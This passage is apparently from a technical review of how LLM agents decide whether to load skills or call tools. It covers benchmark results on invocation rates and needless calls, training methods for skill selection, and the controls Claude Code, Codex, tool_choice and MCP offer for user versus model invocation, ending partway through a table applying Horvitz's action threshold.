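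Vercel still recommends skills for procedures that a user starts deliberately, such as upgrading a project to a new version of Next.js. Its index suits knowledge that an agent needs on nearly every task, but an agent that covers 50 subjects couldn't load an 8-kilobyte index for each one in every session.

Missing a skill matters less if the agent has another good source. Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* compares skills with documentation that Wix had improved for agents. Agents completed 78 percent of one group of coding tasks with the skills and 85 percent with the documentation. In another group, they completed 80 percent with either. Much of the trouble came from small mistakes in the skills, such as a code sample that wouldn't build because it left out a line. However, the agents judged their own success, and Wix didn't report how often they loaded the skills.

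### Does the model or the harness explain the misses?

The largest gap in invocation rates comes from *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. They installed all 83 and asked agents to carry out 40 audits covering 120 known flaws. They did not instruct the agents to use skills.

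| Harness | Model | Audits with a skill loaded | Flaws found without skills | Flaws found with skills available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 | 79 | 97 |
| Antigravity | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 of 40 | 47 | 50 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 40 | 62 | 64 |
| Codex | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 34 | 32 |
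| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | 32 | 29 |

GPT-5.5 loaded 27 different skills over the 40 audits, often several in one audit. In one audit, it began with a general auditing skill, then added skills for bridges between blockchains, tokens, precise arithmetic and upgradeable contracts as it reached the relevant code. Gao and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.5 comparison twice and found similar gains, of 16 and 22 flaws.

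Each of the other combinations had only one run, so the smaller changes mean little. Claude Opus 4.8 found two more flaws when skills were available, although it loaded no skills.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model largely determines whether an agent loads skills and that the harness has little influence. Their best evidence does show that the model matters, since in the Codex harness GPT-5.5 loaded skills in every audit while DeepSeek loaded none.

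The evidence that the harness doesn't matter is weaker. DeepSeek loaded almost no skills in any of the three harnesses, so its results couldn't show a difference between them. GPT-5.5 might have shown one, but it ran only in Codex. Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite, attributing Kimi's higher loading rate to the harness, but their comparison was equally incomplete because each model ran only in its own harness.

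Li and colleagues provide a better test, because they ran three models in two harnesses each, with the same tasks and skills:

| Model | Invocation rate in its vendor's harness | Invocation rate in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% (Codex) | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% (Gemini CLI) | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.2% (Claude Code) | 74.3% |

Changing the harness changed Gemini's invocation rate by 36 percentage points. Rates also varied by model, from 46.4 to 92.0 percent within OpenHands. A harness can also affect success in ways other than changing how often skills are loaded. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61.2 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 53.1 percent in OpenHands, even though it loaded skills a little less often in Claude Code.

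The task and the set of skills seem to matter at least as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro loaded skills in just one of its 120 audits, but in 69.3 percent of its SkillsBench runs in OpenHands. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had an invocation rate of 68.2 percent on SkillsBench, but with the newer Opus 4.8 it loaded no skills in 40 audits.

The audit agents chose from 83 skills on closely related subjects, while the benchmark agents had a few that people had picked for the task. A model may also try to read code for mistakes without help. Ye and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why models rarely searched for skills on logic problems. An invocation rate measured on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even with the same model and harness.

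### How misses compound

As with tool searches, the more skills a task needs, the more likely the agent is to miss at least one. Suppose a team splits its deployment procedure into four skills, one each for testing, building, uploading and checking the site. If the agent has a 60 percent chance of loading each skill, independently of the others, it will load all four only about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). At 50 percent each, the figure is about 6 percent. To load all four in 90 percent of deployments, it would need to load each one about 97 percent of the time. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the 60 percent example and notes that the real figure may differ, because one decision can affect the next and an agent may recover from a miss.

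If the agent tended to load either all four skills or none, for instance, the chance of loading all four could be as high as 60 percent. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that misses do cluster this way. Claude loaded at least one hand-picked skill in 62 percent of runs and all of them in 49 percent. If every task had two skills and Claude decided on each one independently, a 62 percent chance of loading at least one would imply only a 15 percent chance of loading both. Tasks with a single skill would account for some of the difference, but probably not all.

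Misses also accumulate when an agent needs the same skill repeatedly. A deploy skill with an invocation rate of 95 percent has only a 60 percent chance of loading in all of the next ten deployments (0.95¹⁰). A deployment without the skill won't necessarily go wrong, since the agent may run the tests anyway, but the team can't rely on that.

A few successful trials don't establish that a skill loads reliably. If a skill loaded 95 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no misses would be 60 percent in ten trials and about 5 percent in 60 trials. Lee and colleagues therefore require 60 successes in 60 trials before they accept a skill for their main experiment.

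### Two larger experiments without results

Lee and colleagues plan to measure skill invocation directly in 20,400 trials. They will run both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in each of four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. The tasks involve a small web server and cover adding a feature, testing, code quality and security. Each task has one matching skill, and the standard catalogue contains that skill and three distractors.

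A trial counts as an invocation if a tool call returns any of the text of SKILL.md. Whether the agent completes the task doesn't affect the count, and the bodies of the skills contain only generic instructions. The nine hypotheses include these comparisons:

| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| The name and description | From an uninformative name with no description to a full statement of what the skill does and when to use it |
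| The size of the catalogue | 1, 6, 14 or 140 skills |
| Pressure to use skills | No instruction, a suggestion, a general order, or an order that names the skill |
| Discouragement | An instruction to avoid skills, placed in a code comment, a project file or a prompt |
| The number of tasks | One request, or all four in a single message |

The last comparison will measure how often an agent loads all four relevant skills, which tests the compounding calculation against real decisions. The comparison of instructions will also count how often agents load an irrelevant skill under pressure.

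Most conditions have only ten trials for each task, model and harness, so a difference of less than 40 percentage points between two such conditions can't reach statistical significance. The study will therefore detect large effects but miss many moderate ones. Lee and colleagues have published the plan and the costs of a small pilot, but no invocation rates.

Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, plan to measure how much of a skill's benefit survives when the agent has to find it. Their agents will attempt each task with no skills, with skills that a person has picked, and with a library from which the agent must choose. If the success rates are P₀, Pₛ and Pₐ, the share of the benefit that remains is:

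(Pₐ − P₀) / (Pₛ − P₀)

Results from Liu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much benefit remains when skills must be found by search. When Claude could choose whether to load skills, hand-picked skills raised its success rate from 35.4 to 51.2 percent. Skills found by searching the larger pool raised it to 40.1 percent, a gain about 30 percent as large (4.7 versus 15.8 percentage points).

Dong and colleagues will run 11 models in each of four harnesses, which should separate the effect of the model from that of the harness better than any published test. They will also run every condition with and without memory of earlier successes, because an agent that remembers how it solved a task may no longer need the skill.

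Dong and colleagues' evaluation is still in progress, and they have not yet published any results. It has only four tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology. In one, the agent has to identify a crystal from its diffraction pattern. With three repeats, the full plan comes to 3,168 runs, but that many runs of four tasks can't show how skills perform across other kinds of work. Some of the skills belong to collaborators and will remain private, so outsiders won't be able to check how closely they fit the tasks. One of the researchers works for the company behind Ginkley, one of the harnesses.

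## When do agents use a tool or skill they do not need, and can they learn to choose better?

An agent can also use a tool or skill it doesn't need, such as by searching the web for a fact the model could have stated correctly or loading a skill whose instructions don't suit the task. A needless tool call mostly wastes time and money, but a needless skill can do more damage because its instructions stay in the context and can influence every later step. Li and colleagues found that agents did worse with hand-picked skills on 13 of 87 tasks. Ye and colleagues found that adding skills automatically caused a model to fail some tasks it could solve without them.

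### When no available tool can help

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), an early benchmark, tests whether models recognise when they can't or shouldn't yet call a tool. Its 3,652 questions require outside information, such as live data or a database record. The model can call a tool, ask the user for a missing detail, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because the model would have to make it up.

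Ross and colleagues took questions from an existing benchmark, each with a tool that could answer it, and had a language model write two variants of each. One left out a detail the tool required, so the right response was to ask for it. The other asked for something related that the tool couldn't provide, such as a student's grades when the tool only looked up student records.

| Model | Right response | Called a tool when it had none |
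|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64% | 22% |

These models are now old, and the GPT results come from a smaller sample of 300 questions, but Ross and colleagues' attempt to fix the problem is still relevant. They added examples of all three right responses to the training data of a model with 4 billion parameters. Its share of right responses rose from 48 to 68 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 57.9 to 51.7 percent because it now called tools too rarely. Training on pairs of right and wrong responses reduced that loss, and a model with 8 billion parameters had no such loss.

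### When the model could answer alone

Every When2Call question needs outside information, so the benchmark can't measure calls that a model could do without. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool to measure these unnecessary calls. It has 2,700 test tasks in arithmetic, factual recall and step-by-step procedures, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France or the output of `print(2+3)`, while a hard one might involve arithmetic with numbers in the trillions or an invented fact that only the tool can supply.

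Sun and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. With no instruction about when to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two per task.

Prompts that discouraged calls reduced them, but also cut calls that the models needed. The table shows average changes across the six models, compared with giving no instruction. The last row shows results for a method that Sun and colleagues propose.

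| Method | Calls per easy task | Accuracy, easy | Calls per hard task | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.55 | −6.3 points | −0.35 | −11.1 points |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.72 | −18.1 points | −0.69 | −41.4 points |
| Probe&Prefill | −0.66 | −1.1 points | −0.24 | −0.8 points |

When the model was told to use tools sparingly, avoiding one call per task would lower accuracy by about 11 points on easy tasks and 32 on hard ones. A milder instruction to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Asking the model to reason about whether it needed a tool sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent because it described a tool call but never produced a valid one.

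The loss of accuracy on easy tasks means some of those calls were useful. Whether a task needs a tool depends partly on the model. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) counts a tool as necessary if a model fails at least one of ten attempts without it. By this test, different models need help with different questions. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that a tool call can lower performance when a model already does well without the tool.

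Probe&Prefill uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the prompt. The probe predicts whether the model would fail without a tool. The harness then begins the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues from there. The method cut tool calls by 38 percent overall and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

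The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random task that needs a tool higher than a random one that doesn't. Sun and colleagues conclude that models already "know" when they need a tool but fail to act on it, though strictly the result shows that a trained classifier can predict failure from a model's internal state. Like GAVEL, the probe requires access to that state, which most commercial APIs don't provide.

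### How a loaded skill goes wrong

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, traced what changes when an agent has a skill. (The smart contract study has a similar title but is separate work.) They used a model to write skills from earlier attempts at benchmark tasks, then ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI with and without them. A language model sorted the results of 528 matched comparisons:

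| Result | Without a skill | With a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 312 | 326 |
| Failure in carrying out or checking the work | 197 | 124 |
| Failure in applying guidance, or an outside limit such as time | 19 | 78 |

Skills prevented many practical failures, such as a badly configured environment or output in the wrong format. But agents also failed in new ways, which offset most of that benefit. In 10 percent of the runs with a skill, the agent misapplied the guidance or ignored it. It might follow the steps mechanically, miss a condition, or carry over an assumption that didn't hold for the task.

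These categories are somewhat rough. The judge also put 0.8 percent of the runs without a skill in the "misapplied or ignored" category, although those agents had no skill to misapply. The category combines two different mistakes, ignoring useful guidance and following bad guidance, so the 10 percent doesn't measure needless use alone.

Skills based only on failed attempts provide clearer evidence of harm. Agents did worse with these skills than with no skill in all six combinations of agent and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 59.4 percent of runs with no skill, 51.6 percent with skills written from failures, and 75.5 percent with skills written from successes.

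Opening the wrong skill seems to do much less harm than following it. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave agents between 5 and 100 skills, always including the right ones. As the number of skills grew, the share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent, yet the success rate rose slightly, from 36.4 to 39.3 percent. The agents often opened several skills, and a related skill could still help somewhat. The main drawback of opening extra skills is probably the context they use.

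### Fewer misses, more needless use

A stronger instruction to use skills should reduce misses, but it also encourages the agent to load skills on tasks that don't need them. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks, of which 40 need a skill and 60 don't. The counts in this table are invented:

| Instruction | Loads a needed skill | Misses a needed skill | Loads a skill needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 3 |
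| "Check whether a skill would help" | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| "Always use a skill" | 38 | 2 | 45 |

The invocation rate covers only the 40 tasks that need a skill, so it leaves out loads on tasks that don't. The rate rises from 50 to 75 to 95 percent as the instruction gets stricter, but with the strictest instruction, more than half of all loads are unnecessary.

The best choice depends on how much harm those loads do. Suppose a needed skill saves a task half the time and a needless one makes a task fail one time in ten. The strict instruction then gains a net 14.5 tasks (19 − 4.5), slightly more than the mild instruction's 13.8. If a needless skill makes one task in five fail, the strict instruction gains only 10 tasks and the mild one 12.6.

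Access to skills worsens results often enough to affect this choice. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared paired runs with and without access to skills on several benchmarks. Access improved the outcome in about 14 percent of pairs, worsened it in about 8 percent and made no clear difference in the rest. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

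A team that changes its instructions should therefore test them on tasks that don't need the skill as well as on tasks that do. Vercel's experience with wording suggests checking the finished work too, because its agent could load the right skill and still neglect the rest of the project. A better selection method would reduce both unnecessary uses of a skill and failures to use one that is needed.

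### Descriptions that include exclusions

A skill's description can include when not to use the skill. For example, adding "Do not use for drafts or previews" to the deploy skill's description would help the model skip the skill when a user asks to see a page before it goes live.

Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026), in *SKILLAXE*, measure how clearly a skill draws this line. Their program extracts phrases that describe when to use the skill and phrases that describe when not to. It converts each phrase, along with its context, into a vector and finds the closest pair of opposites:

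boundary sharpness = min (1 − cos(e⁺, e⁻))

Here e⁺ is the vector for a phrase that calls for the skill, and e⁻ is the vector for one that rules it out. A value near zero means the two phrases are so similar that a request could easily match both. A language model then rewrites the skill using this measure and others, including whether the skill improves the result and whether the agent follows the skill's instructions.

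One round of rewriting raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate with model-written skills from 32.5 to 41.6 percent on 77 SkillsBench tasks. This is weak evidence for the value of exclusions, because each skill came with the task the model had written it for, and the agent had little opportunity to load it for the wrong one. The gain came from agents producing gradable output on more tasks (72.7 percent, up from 49.4 percent). Better instructions could explain that increase even if the agents got no better at choosing skills.

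Exclusions also make descriptions longer, and the catalogue has limited space. *SkillReducer* (2026) found that 26.4 percent of the skill descriptions it examined were missing or too short, while others included details that didn't help with selection. Its program writes missing descriptions and cuts long ones to the words that distinguish a skill from its competitors. It checks each new description with a simulated selection test, then sends the same requests to Claude Code to see whether the skill still loads. These checks can detect a description that has become too short to work, but they don't show whether the agent needed the skill.

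Shortening a skill's description saves catalogue space, but shortening the whole skill may not save money. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found that the cost of running the agent stayed the same or rose slightly.

### Learning when to load and when to skip

To improve an agent's choices from experience, a system needs to know whether loading a skill helped. Success rates alone can be misleading. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) describes a study of 17 models in which a skill could lower a model's success on the tasks where the model loaded it, yet the model could still succeed more often on those tasks than on the rest. This can happen if the model tends to load skills for easier tasks.

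Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, avoid this problem by running each task with and without the skill. They did this for 240 questions in logic and medical calculation:

| | Correct without the skill | Wrong without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the skill | 204 | 23 |
| Wrong with the skill | 7 | 6 |

A log of the runs with skills would record 227 successes out of 240. But the model also answered 204 of those 227 questions correctly without a skill, so the skill made the difference in only 23 cases. In 7 other cases, the model answered correctly without the skill but incorrectly with it.

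Their system, SkillApt, uses these pairs to decide whether to load a skill for a new task. It finds up to five earlier tasks with the most similar wording and calculates a score:

p = (0.5 + Σ wy) / (1 + Σ w)

The weight w is the similarity between an earlier task and the new one. The value y is 1 if the model was right only with the skill, 0 if it was right only without it, and 0.5 if the skill made no difference. SkillApt loads the skill if p is above 0.5. For example, suppose all five earlier tasks have a similarity of 0.4, and the skill helped with one and made no difference to the other four. Then Σ wy = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, Σ w = 2, and p = 1.7 / 3, or about 0.57, so SkillApt loads the skill. If the model had been right only without the skill on one of those four, p would be exactly 0.5 and SkillApt would not load it.

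With no evidence, SkillApt skips every skill, and the model answered 81.9 percent of 160 new questions correctly. With evidence from 12 pairs of runs per skill, accuracy rose to 91.3 percent, and SkillApt loaded a skill for only 26.3 percent of the questions. A language model that decided without this evidence was equally accurate but loaded a skill for 98.8 percent of the questions, so SkillApt's advantage over it was using less context. But SkillApt needs 24 runs per skill to collect its evidence, and must repeat them for each model.

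SelSkill, the system that Chen and colleagues propose, trains the model itself. It finds points in a task where the model is uncertain about what to write next. From each point, it runs the task to the end twice, once with the agent loading a skill and once with the agent skipping it. SelSkill marks the successful run as better, or the shorter one if both succeed, and discards the pair if both fail. Training then makes the better choice more likely, using only the first few turns after the split so that later actions don't obscure the effect of the decision. SelSkill also trains on pairs of complete successful and failed runs.

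In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, giving Qwen3-8B access to skills lowered its success rate by about 3 percentage points. After SelSkill training, its success rate was 7.8 points higher than without skills, and it loaded 0.44 skills per task instead of 2.55. The same training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 18.5 to 24.2 percent on a test of multi-step function calls, but that model loaded skills more often than before. Training can therefore help models that load too few skills as well as those that load too many.

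*SkillGate* (2026) addresses a different training problem. Reinforcement learning often gives a whole run one score, based on whether the agent completed the task. Only a few of the run's tokens name the skill to load, so the choice of skill receives very little of the training signal, and some of that signal is wrong. SkillGate scores those tokens separately and applies the outcome score only to the tokens that carry out the task.

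In tests on five benchmarks, SkillGate reduced a model's exposure to misleading skills by two thirds, and the model outperformed the same model trained only on final outcomes. The size of the gain is uncertain because each configuration had only one training run. The method requires training tasks with a known correct skill and can't reward the model for choosing no skill, so it teaches the model which skill to read more than whether to read one.

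### Stating the need, or using a trigger

A harness can instead ask the model to state what it needs before it chooses a skill. *Imagine Before Acting* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach because requests often don't name the method they call for. Its system, SkillDreamer, has the model state the capability the current step requires, then choose a skill that provides it or continue without one. The system repeats this instruction every five actions so the model is less likely to neglect it during a long task.

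SkillDreamer also uses these statements to search for skills before the task starts. The model writes an imaginary skill for each capability it expects to need, and SkillDreamer searches for real skills that resemble it. With one small embedding model, this raised the share of right skills in the top five results from 52.7 to 60.4 percent.

When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash access to the right skills, it loaded them more often if its written reasoning stated the capability it needed. This is a correlation, and it concerns failures to load needed skills. A prompt that asks the model to state the capability it needs at every step might also encourage it to find a use for a skill it doesn't need. The Llama results from When2Tool are another reason to test such a prompt on the particular model before relying on it.

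A trigger loads a skill automatically when a condition is met. The deploy skill, for example, might load whenever the agent builds the website. The agent then can't miss the skill, but it also receives the deployment instructions when it has built the site only for a preview.

*RESKILL* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers but revises them during training. A language model examines successful and failed runs, proposes changes to the skills and their triggers, and checks that each new trigger fires often enough. Training then compares the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps the better one. Each skill also includes a note on when to follow it, so after a trigger loads a skill, the model still has to judge whether the guidance applies.

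Qwen3-4B completed 89.8 percent of ALFWorld tasks when trained with ReSkill, compared with 83.9 percent with SkillRL, another method that trains a model with skills, and 75.3 percent with reinforcement learning without skills. These gains reflect the whole method, including better skills and further training, so they don't show how much the triggers contributed. The library also held only eight skills, and it would be harder to keep triggers from overlapping in a library of hundreds.

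### Which models the tests used

The methods that retrain a model have only been shown to work on small ones:

| Method | Retrains the model? | Models in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|
| SkillAxe | No | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| SkillApt | No | Claude and a model called Terra |
| SkillDreamer | No | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Probe&Prefill | No, but reads its internal state | Qwen3 and Llama 3, 1.7 to 70 billion parameters |
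| SelSkill | Yes | Qwen3, 4 to 14 billion parameters |
| SkillGate | Yes | A model with 9 billion parameters |
| ReSkill | Yes | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion parameters |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is recent, but newer Claude models have replaced Opus 4.5. Teams that use a commercial model through an API usually can't train it with SelSkill, SkillGate or ReSkill, but they can rewrite descriptions, collect paired runs or change the prompt. They should measure both errors again whenever they change models, because a stronger model may no longer need a skill that helped the old one.

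## When should a person choose the skill instead of the model?

Better descriptions and training can reduce a model's mistakes in choosing skills, but a team can also take the choice away from the model by having a person name the skill or the application require it. Most products let the model choose by default.

### Starting a skill by name

In Claude Code, a user starts a skill by beginning a message with a slash and the skill's name, such as `/deploy-website`. Any text after the name goes to the skill as input, so `/fix-issue 123` puts the number 123 wherever the skill's author left a placeholder. In the terminal, a user can start up to six skills at once by listing them at the beginning of a message.

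According to Anthropic, typing a skill's slash name after ordinary text allows the model to start the skill but doesn't itself start it. A user who asks "Is the pricing page ready for `/deploy-website`?" may only want an opinion, yet has allowed the model to run the skill. The user can avoid this by leaving off the slash.

In Codex, the user types `$` to mention a skill in the prompt or runs `/skills`. OpenAI calls this "explicit invocation" and calls automatic selection "implicit invocation".

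### Restricting who can start a skill

By default, both the user and the model can start any skill in Claude Code or Codex. If an author writes a deploy skill and changes no settings, the model can start it on its own.

In Claude Code, adding `disable-model-invocation: true` to a skill's frontmatter means that only the user can start it. Anthropic recommends this for procedures that have side effects or depend on timing, such as committing code, deploying a website or sending a Slack message. Otherwise, the model might deploy code because it looks ready. The harness leaves the skill's name and description out of the model's context. If the model tries to start the skill anyway, perhaps because a project file mentions it, the harness blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the steps another way. The model will then usually suggest that the user type the command. The harness doesn't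 enforce the instruction to avoid other methods, so a team that must prevent the model from deploying also needs a permission rule.

A second field, `user-invocable: false`, reserves a skill for the model. Anthropic's example is `legacy-system-context`, which explains how an old system works. The model may need this background, but a user would have no reason to invoke the skill as a command.

Users can also restrict a skill without editing its file, which helps when the skill belongs to a shared project. In the `skillOverrides` setting, `user-invocable-only` hides a skill from the model but not from the user, and `off` hides it from both. The setting doesn't affect plugin skills.

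Codex has one equivalent setting, `allow_implicit_invocation: false`, which the skill's author puts in a separate file in the skill's folder. Codex can also receive skills from a remote environment, such as a cloud workspace. *Executor-Provided Skills in Codex CLI v0.146* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex omits explicit-only remote skills from its list of available skills, but that the orchestrator, which coordinates the work, can still select them. Vaughan suggests this arrangement for replacing credentials and deploying to production.

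These restrictions aren't part of the Agent Skills standard, so a team that uses both products has to set them separately in each. Anthropic's claude.ai rejects an uploaded skill if its frontmatter contains a field outside the standard. An author who deletes `disable-model-invocation` to make the upload work also removes the restriction that kept the model from invoking the skill on its own.

### Requiring or forbidding tool calls

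Developers who build their own agents on a model API have a similar setting for tools, called `tool_choice`. Anthropic and OpenAI offer the same four options:

| Effect | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to call a tool | `auto` | `auto` |
| The model must call a tool but chooses which | `any` | `required` |
| The model must call a particular tool | `tool`, with its name | `function`, with its name |
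| The model can't call a tool | `none` | `none` |

Both companies use `auto` by default when a request includes tools. The OpenAI column uses the definitions republished by LangChain, a toolkit for building agents.

Anthropic's API forces a tool call by writing the beginning of the model's reply, so that the model continues straight into a tool request. The model can't explain itself or ask a question first. If an application forces `get_weather` when the user hasn't named a city, the model may have to guess one.

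Forcing one tool can also prevent useful calls to others. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer wanted an agent to record its plan with the `update_plan` tool and start reading files in the same reply. Naming `update_plan` guaranteed that call but ruled out any others. The `required` option permitted several calls but didn't guarantee `update_plan` would be among them.

Some of Anthropic's newest models don't allow forced tool calls. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 return an error if a request forces one, and Fable 5.2 has the same restriction. These models always write out their reasoning before they answer, and a forced call would skip that step. Anthropic explains that the model would put its reasoning into the tool's inputs instead, which would make the inputs worse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Opus 5.5 as another model that always reasons first, so Opus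 5.5 probably has the same restriction.

For models that reject forced calls, Anthropic suggests using `auto` with an instruction such as "Use the get_weather tool in your response." The model will usually call the tool, but the API doesn't guarantee it. An application that must have the weather can call the weather service directly and put the result in the prompt.

Skills have no direct equivalent of a forced tool call, so harnesses mostly rely on standing instructions. For example, if a project defines a skill named `verify`, Claude Code instructs the model to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. Claude Code leaves out this instruction if the team has set the skill so that only users can invoke it, because the model couldn't follow the instruction.

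### Prompts, resources and tools in MCP

The Model Context Protocol specifies who chooses each of the three things a server can offer. The user chooses prompts, for example from a menu or with a slash command. The application chooses resources, such as a file's contents or a project's history, and adds them to the context. The model chooses tools.

A web hosting company's MCP server could offer a release checklist as a prompt, the live server's status as a resource, and an upload function as a tool. The user would start the checklist, the application would attach the status, and the model would decide when to upload.

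The protocol doesn't enforce these intended uses. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) leaves applications free to present tools in any way, so an application could turn the upload function into a button that only a person can press. Resources are similarly flexible. An application might let the user pick files from a list or suggest some based on the conversation. But Model Context Protocol describes prompts as requiring "explicit invocation rather than automatic triggering".

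Who decides when to use a feature doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake could do. In the Model Context Protocol's examples, the application decides when to read a calendar, while the model decides when to create an event or send a message. Sending a message by mistake is usually worse than reading a calendar unnecessarily. The protocol partly makes up for this by recommending that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

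### What happens if nobody steps in

The next table compares the main controls. The last column covers an agent that is working with no person watching.

| Control | Who decides | What the model sees beforehand | If no person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with default settings | User or model | Name and description | The model may start it |
| `disable-model-invocation: true` (Claude Code) | User | Nothing | It doesn't start |
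| `user-invocable: false` (Claude Code) | Model | Name and description | The model may start it |
| `allow_implicit_invocation: false` (Codex) | User | Nothing, if the skill comes from a remote environment | Codex doesn't start it on its own |
| `tool_choice` set to `auto` | Model | Tool definitions | The model may call a tool |
| `tool_choice` set to `any` or `required` | Application requires a call, model picks the tool | Tool definitions | The model calls at least one tool |
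| `tool_choice` set to a named tool | Application | Tool definitions | The model calls that tool |
| MCP prompt | User | Usually nothing | Nothing happens |
| MCP resource | Application | Whatever the application adds | The application may add it |
| MCP tool | Model | Tool definition | The model may call it |

### The case for choosing by hand

Manual invocation is predictable. When a user types `/deploy-website`, the harness loads the skill's instructions even if the skill's description doesn't match the request well. This prevents the agent from overlooking the skill, which agents on SkillsBench often did, but the agent may still not follow the instructions.

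A person may also have information that the model lacks. The code for the pricing page may be finished, but the marketing team might not announce the new prices until noon, or a colleague might be halfway through a change to the database. Vercel's advice to use skills for procedures that a user starts deliberately suits such cases.

A person should also choose when a skill can take a long time and use many tokens. For this reason, Claude Code's built-in `/verify` skill, which launches the user's program to check that a change works, runs only when the user asks for it. Skills that only a user can start also take up no space in the catalogue, so they can't distract the model from the right skill for another task.

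The main drawback of choosing a skill by hand is that the user has to know it exists and remember its name. That becomes difficult with dozens of skills, such as the 84 that Crosley's Claude Code user had installed. The menu may not help, because it leaves out a subfolder's skills until the model has worked with a file there. Until then, the user can't start those skills by name either.

A project might also have two skills with the same name, such as one deploy skill at the top level and another in the folder `apps/web`. Typing `/deploy` runs the top-level skill, and typing `/apps/web:deploy` runs the other, so someone who types the short form out of habit could deploy the wrong site. When the model chooses, Claude Code lists both skills and tells the model to use the one whose folder contains the files it is working on, so automatic selection may be more accurate here.

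The user also has to be present to choose the skill. If the need is predictable, they can choose in advance by scheduling a task in Claude Code with the skill as its prompt. But scheduled tasks that run in Anthropic's cloud can't use a skill stored only on the user's computer.

### The case for automatic selection

Many needs for a skill can't be predicted. If the rollback instructions were a separate skill that only a user could start, and the pricing page failed to load at night, the site would stay broken until someone woke up and started the skill.

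Automatic selection also doesn't require the user to know the library. A new employee can ask for the pricing page to go live without having heard of the deploy skill. Some tasks, such as GPT-5.5's smart contract audits, need more skills than a person could easily name in advance.

When the model chooses, it misses some skills it needs and uses others it doesn't. In an undated guide that may describe older models, Anthropic warns that Claude can be "over-eager to call tools" under the `auto` setting. The guide suggests prompting the model to search the web only for questions it can't confidently answer. Sun and colleagues found that such prompts can also cut calls the model needs.

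With the default settings, a user who notices that the model has missed a skill can start it by typing its name. But this can't undo an unwanted deployment, so whether the model should be able to start a skill depends largely on how much harm a wrong start would do.

### A threshold for acting

Software designers faced this choice long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that added automatic scheduling to Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

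Leaving aside the option of asking, there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number that represents how good it is for the user:

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want the action |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| Program doesn't act | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

Here A means that the program acts, G means that the user has the goal, and ¬ means "not". If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are:

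acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The program should act when the first is larger. To find the threshold, let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, or u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). Let C be the cost of acting when the user doesn't want it, or u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Acting is then better when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + B)

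Only the ratio of C to B matters, so any unit will do. With invented values for two skills, the thresholds are:

| Skill | C | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.09 |
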